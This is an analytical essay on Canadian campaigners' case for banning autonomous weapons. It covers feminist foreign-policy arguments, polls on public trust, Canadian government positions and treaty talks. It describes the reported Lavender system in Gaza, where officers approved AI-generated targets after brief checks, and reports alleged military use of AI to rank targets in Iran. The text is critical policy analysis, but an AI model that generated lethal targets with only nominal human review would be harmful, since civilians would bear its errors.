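Some defenders of autonomous weapons say these weapons would make war more humane because robots, unlike soldiers, would not rape. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the political scientist Charli Carpenter complained that this argument kept coming up at the first expert meeting in Geneva in May 2014. PRIO's own writers had debated a law professor who held this view.

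Hunt replied that anyone who says this "does not understand sexual violence". She wrote that most rape in war is a tactic against women and men that has little to do with the lust of individual soldiers, and that nothing would stop a commander from using an autonomous weapon for it. Carpenter had made much the same case, arguing that international criminal law defines rape broadly enough to include penetration with an object, and that people who can program a machine to kill could program it to do that. A later PRIO article adds that a robot, unlike a soldier, cannot refuse an order to rape.

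How much this proves depends on whether commanders order most wartime rapes or mostly tolerate rapes that soldiers commit on their own initiative. Commanders who order rape could turn to other soldiers, or conceivably to machines. If they mostly tolerate it, an army with fewer soldiers among civilians might commit fewer rapes. Researchers have found both patterns, and Hunt cited nothing for her view that rape is a tactic "most of the time". Her claim about machines is also speculative, since the autonomous weapons that armies want are mainly drones, missiles and guns. But that also weakens her opponents' argument, because a drone does not replace the soldiers who search houses and guard prisoners, and those soldiers have the most opportunity to rape.

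### The appeal to feminist foreign policy

Hunt addressed these arguments to governments that had promised a feminist foreign policy. She used the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy's definition of such a policy as a framework that puts the everyday experience of marginalised communities first and questions the usual reliance on military force. In Hunt's view, a government cannot consistently pursue a policy meant to dismantle imbalances of power and accept weapons that would magnify them. In *Feminist Foreign Policy and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the centre adds that the policy requires officials to keep in mind the people their decisions affect, while automation lessens the gravity of a decision to kill.

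The argument from consistency applies only to governments with a feminist foreign policy. In 2020 Hunt named Canada, Sweden, Mexico, France and Luxembourg, but Sweden dropped its policy in 2022. Hunt also thought in 2020 that a ban was possible within two to three years with enough political will. The argument also depends on Hunt's claims about bias and human judgement, because a policy that is critical of all military force gives no special reason to ban autonomous weapons ahead of tanks or artillery. If engineers removed the measurable bias, that reason would have to come from deliberate targeting by sex or from the loss of human judgement.

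### Lavender

The clearest reported case of sex as a targeting criterion involves software that is not an autonomous weapon. *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call, described how the Israeli army used the software to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation relied on six unnamed intelligence officers.

By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and the army set the rating at which someone became a potential target. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians with similar patterns of communication. Hunt's point about biased data applies here too, though the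 bias involves occupation rather than race or gender.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names from Lavender's list by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the evidence behind each name. For suspected junior militants, officers only had to check that the target was a man, often from his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. An officer identified as B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Officers could notice if a militant had passed his phone to his wife, but not if he had passed it to his son or brother. Common Dreams quotes B. as saying that this happened often and caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

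Checking that a target was male did little to establish that he was a militant. If a quarter of Gaza's 2.3 million people were adult men and 30,000 of them were militants, the upper end of the pre-war estimates for Hamas that Inkstick cites, then roughly 95 of every 100 men were not militants. Lavender's list reached 37,000 names at its peak. If one in ten was wrong, the army had marked 3,700 people in error, and probably more, since B. said that on days without targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The male-only rule did not protect women, because the army often bombed the men at home at night, with their families inside.

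The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute most of this. They told the *Guardian* that the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. They said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. Outsiders cannot check the officers' accounts, and the two sides could both be partly right if officers neglected written rules. But the denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with a video, obtained by +972 Magazine, of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The commander did stress that people made the final decisions.

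Later assessments tend to support the officers' account. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender and three other Israeli tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) again reported 20-second reviews and systems that routinely ran at confidence levels as low as 80 per cent.

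A week after the investigation, Hunt responded in "Lavender Haze: AI and the bombing of civilians in Gaza", a post for Mines Action Canada. She wrote that Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it did the work of an intelligence officer while people still chose whom to attack from the list and used ordinary bombs. She objected that it reduced people to data, blurred responsibility and weakened human control, and said the army's reported willingness to kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant stretched proportionality "beyond recognition". Above all, she did not want fascination with the technology to distract readers from the human decisions about when to strike and with which bombs.

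Hunt did not mention the male-only check, although it illustrates her earlier argument better than anything she had cited. If the officers are right, the army treated sex as evidence, which left a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake with no protection. The case also complicates her argument, because in 2019 and 2020 she expected the harm to come from removing human judgement, but in Gaza people devised the discriminatory rule and a person applied it.

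A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not cover Lavender. The general duty of human control that Hannon proposed might cover it if states applied that duty to every weapon, because an officer with 20 seconds and a voice recording would not meet it. But the Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, and Hunt said only that states might decide to include such intelligence systems. Her complaints about proportionality and precautions rest on law that already applies, so they do not depend on a new treaty.

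Other feminist organisations have gone further. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) has extended its case to decision-support systems in Gaza, and distinguishes keeping a human in the loop from meaningful human control. WILPF asks states to prohibit all military use of AI. That would cover Lavender, but also software that schedules repairs or helps to find mines. Governments that reject a narrower treaty would be unlikely to accept it.

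## Public trust in AI and what they ask of Canada

Hannon and Hunt have long asked the Canadian government to outlaw autonomous weapons at home and to lead other countries towards a treaty. They remind it that Canada led the way to a treaty on landmines, and that many Canadian AI researchers want it to do the same for autonomous weapons. They also warn that people who see AI kill may stop trusting it in their hospitals and workplaces. Because the government has invested heavily in AI, that warning gives it a practical reason to act, even if the moral argument does not persuade it.

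### Hannon on Parliament Hill

Hannon made the landmine comparison on Parliament Hill in April 2014. Not long ago, he said, the world "considered the landmine to be the perfect soldier", and Canada led the movement that banned it. He did not object to military robots for jobs such as transport. Global News reported that the Department of National Defence had assured the campaigners it had contracted no research on autonomous weapons. Hannon replied that Canadian companies might still be working on them, since there was "not a lot of transparency". Only Liberal and New Democrat members attended a private breakfast on the subject. The Conservative government, which had not yet ratified the cluster munition convention, did not respond directly.

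His organisation also started an online petition, *Keep Killer Robots Fiction*, for an immediate national prohibition and a global ban. It gathered 413 signatures towards a goal of 1,000, some as late as 2023.

The landmine history supports acting at home first, since Canada's moratorium came nine months before it opened the treaty process. But few Canadian companies were counting on mine sales, while many now hope to sell AI, some of them to armies.

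### How weapons might damage trust

In its opening statement at a UN meeting in April 2015, Mines Action Canada warned that autonomous weapons could erode trust in robots generally and limit the good they might do. Hunt probably read the statement out, since a speakers' directory lists her as speaking at that meeting. Mines Action Canada also gave delegates a memo on the subject, as its *2016* (2016) records.

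Hunt developed the point in her 2019 article for OpenCanada, where she called it "possibly" the most important of her concerns about Canada's AI strategy, to which the federal government had committed $125 million in 2017. A Canadian who sees footage of a drone that chose and killed a family may later refuse to let a hospital use AI to read her scan, even though the two programs share only the name "AI". If enough people react like this, companies lose customers and part of the public investment is wasted.

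This is plausible, but people often distinguish between a technology's civilian and military uses. Drivers rely on satellite navigation, which also guides bombs, and hobbyists kept buying camera drones during years of news about drone strikes. Nuclear power supports Hunt's argument better, because fear of nuclear weapons probably made some people warier of reactors. Public attitudes to AI could follow either pattern.

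### The researchers' letter

On 2 November 2017 four leading AI researchers and the law professor Ian Kerr wrote to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. Two of the researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. In *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) asked Trudeau to make Canada the 20th country to support a ban on autonomous weapons, to announce this at that month's CCW meeting and to help conclude a treaty. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter when it came out, and the total later passed 650.

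Hannon said the letter showed that the Canadian AI community wanted leadership, and he repeated the call for Canada to become the 20th country to support a ban. Hunt told Mines Action Canada that the letter also answered some governments' fear that a ban would hurt civilian research. She had a point, because researchers would be among the first to suffer if it did. But the signatories chose themselves, so their number is weak evidence of what share of the field agreed with them, and researchers can misjudge the effects of a law.

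The researchers' letter asked only for an international ban, although Hunt wrote in 2019 that it had asked for national legislation. She could therefore cite it in support of only half of her request.

In May 2018 the government called a ban "premature, given that the technology does not currently exist", according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Shapiro, 2019). The campaigners thought Canada should act precisely because the technology did not yet exist. Kennedy Stewart, a New Democrat MP, asked in a written question when Trudeau would answer the researchers, and the government tabled its reply on 1 June 2018 (openparliament.ca, 2018).

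### What the polls measured

Hunt's main evidence of public opinion was a survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted for the campaign in 26 countries in December 2018. Among Canadians, 60 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 15 per cent supported them and 25 per cent were unsure. Across all the countries, 61 per cent opposed them and 22 per cent supported them. In a nearly identical survey in January 2017, 55 per cent of Canadians opposed them.

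Hunt called Canadians' opposition "now undeniable". A majority is clearly opposed, though it is less certain that opposition has risen. If Ipsos questioned about 1,000 Canadians each time, the usual margin of error for a change between polls would be roughly four points, only just below the five-point rise. A similar rise worldwide makes the Canadian one somewhat more believable.

With a quarter of Canadians undecided, a change of wording could also change the result a good deal. Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which is a fair definition but leaves out why an army might want them. People might answer differently if the question added that an enemy already had such weapons, or that using them would keep Canadian soldiers out of danger. Some of the opposition is probably firmer, since 67 per cent of those opposed, or about 40 per cent of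 everyone asked, said machines should not be allowed to kill.

Hunt's evidence on trust in civilian AI is a 2017 survey by Proof, a Canadian communications firm. Only 39 per cent of Canadians trusted that AI would contribute positively to the economy, and 25 per cent trusted AI companies to do what was right for the country. These figures show that trust was already low, but not that weapons had lowered it. If anything, they suggest other causes, since few Canadians in 2017 could have seen an autonomous weapon on the news.

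In 2019 and later, Hunt cited no study that linked military AI to trust in civilian AI. Researchers could test the link fairly cheaply by showing half of a random sample a news report about an autonomous weapon killing civilians and the other half an unrelated story, then asking everyone whether they would let AI read a medical scan or assess a loan. They would need to ask again some months later, because a shocking report may change answers only briefly.

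### The engineering students

In 2025 Hunt told the expert group in Geneva about engineering students at the University of Ottawa. From January to April, teams in an introductory design course had converted commercial "Battle Bots", toy robots with a pellet-shooting turret, to peaceful uses. They then wrote manifestos from the robot's point of view. One team wrote, as Hunt also argues, that autonomous weapons lead to "human fear and distrust in technology". She said the students were "unanimously against" the weapons and wanted clear legal guidelines for their careers.

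The students may well have meant it, but this is weak evidence of what engineers think. Mines Action Canada was the "client" for the course, and it wrote when posting Hunt's statement that the problems it sets "highlight the dangers of autonomous weapons systems". Students who have spent a term disarming a robot for a disarmament group are unlikely to write a manifesto in favour of arming it, especially if their work is graded. Hunt also quoted only three teams. An anonymous survey before and after the course, with a comparison group from another course, would show whether the students already held these views or formed them during the course.

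The manifestos are more useful as a sign of what young engineers find persuasive. Another team argued that teaching students to program robots for war makes it normal to think of killing as something to automate. That worry is about the profession's habits and would remain even if the weapons worked perfectly.

### The response to "AI for All"

Canada published a new national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Hunt welcomed its emphasis on improving Canadians' lives, but regretted that it set few limits on harmful uses. The strategy stressed that Canadians would not adopt AI they did not trust. It reported that 36 per cent considered AI harmful to society and half considered it a threat to humanity. In her response for Mines Action Canada, Hunt argued that AI weapons and target selection would deepen this distrust. She asked for a law, "as soon as possible", against developing, producing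 and using autonomous weapons.

Hunt's examples were reports of AI targeting in Gaza and Iran, including the bombing of a school that killed more than 100 children. Reevely (2026) writes in *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* that the American military was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude to choose and rank targets in Iran, but that it was unclear whether the school was one of those targets. This uncertainty may not matter much for Hunt's argument, since people can lose trust over a report that later proves wrong.

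A bigger problem is that Canada did not carry out any of the attacks she cites, so a Canadian law would not have kept Canadians from seeing them in the news. Much of the reporting also concerns software such as Lavender, which proposes targets to people, and the law she requested would not cover it. The argument about trust therefore supports a broad international agreement much better than a national ban. At most, a national ban would let Ottawa and Canadian companies say truthfully that they had no part in such weapons, which might protect trust in the government and those companies, if not in AI as a whole.

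Other remedies for distrust may also matter more than action on autonomous weapons. Giuliani (2026), a student volunteer writing for Mines Action Canada, followed a House of Commons committee's study of AI in Canadian industry. The witnesses who discussed public trust mostly wanted a clear national plan for governing AI, and Giuliani also calls for better privacy law and more openness from companies. Autonomous weapons came up only once, when Bengio called for regulation.

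### Petitions and Parliament

Mines Action Canada's *Pages tagged "Killer Robots"* reports that Hunt announced a parliamentary petition on 10 March 2023. In October the Green MP Elizabeth May presented what was probably the same petition. According to openparliament.ca (2023), the petitioners asked the government to prohibit the domestic development, import and use of autonomous weapons, and to lead work on international rules through the UN General Assembly. Going through the Assembly would avoid the veto that had held up the Geneva talks. MPs had asked written questions about the subject in 2014 and 2018, though May did not think it had come up in the House before.

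Searches turned up no testimony on autonomous weapons by Hannon or Hunt to a House of Commons or Senate committee. Hunt's work reached MPs indirectly when Shapiro's briefing cited her 2019 article on the danger of biased targeting.

### An instruction to the foreign minister

The campaigners came closest to getting what they wanted on 13 December 2019, when Trudeau used a mandate letter to tell his new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to "advance international efforts to ban" fully autonomous weapons. Mandate letters set out what a prime minister expects of a minister, but they are not law. Mines Action Canada called this "pretty big news" after years of Canadian "waffling", and warned that diplomats would need time and resources to carry it out.

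Civil servants took up the instruction. On 12 February 2020 the foreign ministry logged a briefing note for Champagne, *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020). Nine days later he set out his foreign policy priorities in Montreal without mentioning autonomous weapons, as the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares noted in *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* (2020). The pandemic then disrupted diplomacy everywhere. Trudeau formally kept the commitment in place in January 2021, when he told Champagne's successor, Marc Garneau, that his supplementary mandate letter (2021) did not replace earlier commitments.

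The instruction was also narrower than the campaigners' demand, because it covered only "fully" autonomous weapons. Canadian officials later used that term for weapons without "appropriate human involvement", but they have not settled how much involvement is appropriate. A government could comply with the instruction's wording and still allow a weapon that leaves its operator very little to decide.

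### Canada's reasons

In December 2023 Canada supported General Assembly resolution 78/241, along with 163 other states by Canada's count. The resolution asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons, so supporting it did not commit Canada to a treaty. *Canada’s views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, sent in 2024, opposed fully autonomous weapons, partly because removing people would make responsibility hard to trace. Canada accepted that a binding treaty was one option, but found it "unclear at this stage" what gaps in existing law such a treaty would fill.

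They reasoned that the law of war already requires some human control, so a weapon without any is already illegal. They wanted states to agree on what human involvement the law requires, exchange information about their weapons reviews, and accept the principle that weapons that cannot comply with the law are prohibited. That principle adds almost nothing, since using such a weapon is already unlawful.

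If Canada is right about the law, a treaty confirming its view would add little to its obligations and could settle the question for states that interpret the law differently. Officials have a stronger point when they ask exactly what a treaty should require, because the campaigners have not fully defined meaningful human control either. But negotiators could work that out during treaty talks, so it is not much of a reason to delay them.

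The submission is also inconsistent about responsibility. It expresses concern that autonomy would obscure who was responsible, yet it holds commanders accountable for all force under their command, whether a person or a machine applied it. Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian officer, takes the second view. She told Reevely that whoever gives an AI system the freedom to attack is responsible for what it does, and that ignorance of how it works is no excuse. On that view, existing law can identify someone to blame, but it is harder to see how that person could have prevented an attack they could not have foreseen.

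### Allies, defence and a national ban

National Defence has a rule that comes close to what Hunt wants. Its AI strategy requires uses involving lethal force to "always retain the human in the loop". But this is a policy, which a future government could drop without asking Parliament, and the law Hunt wants would be much harder to undo. The *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons* finds that Canada has enacted no meaningful domestic constraints on developing autonomous weapons.

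Opponents of such a law can first point to Canada's allies. Shapiro listed Australia, France, Germany, Britain and the United States among the governments opposed to a ban in 2019. Since then the United States has become keener on these weapons, and it punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI in them. Canada fights alongside these countries, and according to Policy Options (2025) it has agreed with its NATO allies to raise defence and security spending to five per cent of GDP by 2035. If allied forces move to faster automated systems, Canadian commanders who must approve every attack may slow them down or be left out.

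Shapiro noted that weapons that don't need constant contact with an operator may suit remote places such as the Arctic, where Canada has a vast territory to defend. Canadian forces may also face opponents whose machines decide faster than any person can. Daniel Araya of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, told Reevely that automation was "inevitable" because AI was too fast for people to mediate, but he considered it dangerous and wanted international limits.

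Canada's frigates carry the Phalanx gun, which can select and attack targets by itself. If Parliament banned all weapons with this ability, it would have to exempt the Phalanx or accept ships that were easier to sink. West considers automated weapons uncontroversial where only combatants are in range, and worries mainly about attacks in places where civilians live. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would address most of her concern and most of Hannon's moral objection, while allowing the navy to keep the Phalanx.

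Canada's alliances need not prevent such a law. Canada remained in NATO after banning landmines and cluster munitions, even though the United States kept both. But its law on cluster munitions is an awkward compromise, because it makes exceptions for Canadian soldiers in joint operations with allies that use them. Parliament could make similar exceptions for autonomous weapons, though Hunt would presumably object.

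A national ban would also apply to companies. Reevely asked Cohere, Canada's leading AI company, whether it would insist on contract terms to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons, and a spokesperson did not answer directly. A ban would hold Cohere and its Canadian competitors to the same rules, but foreign companies could still take the contracts. This is the strongest practical reason to seek a treaty as well, as Hannon and Hunt always have.

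### Canada's position in November 2026

Canada had moved little by the autumn of 2025. In October it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was "encouraged" by the expert group's progress and that all weapons must comply with the law of war. It complained of "procedural blockages" in the CCW but did not call for a treaty (Global Affairs Canada, *Statement by Canada*, 2025). The 2026 policy brief described Canada's position as "studied ambiguity". It urged Canada to join the states ready to negotiate on the chair's draft, and argued that the draft already matched most of what Canada said it wanted.

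Canada was not among the seven countries that proposed binding negotiations before the November conference. But the members decided by consensus, so Canada accepted the outcome, which NetNewsLedger reported in *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) as more talks without a commitment to binding rules. That outcome fits the position Canada took in 2024 and means it does not yet have to choose between a treaty and the allies who oppose one.

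Hunt's request for a national law does not depend on those talks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, discussed his country's preference for targeted AI laws over one comprehensive act. A short act against weapons that choose human targets would suit that approach, if the government wanted one.
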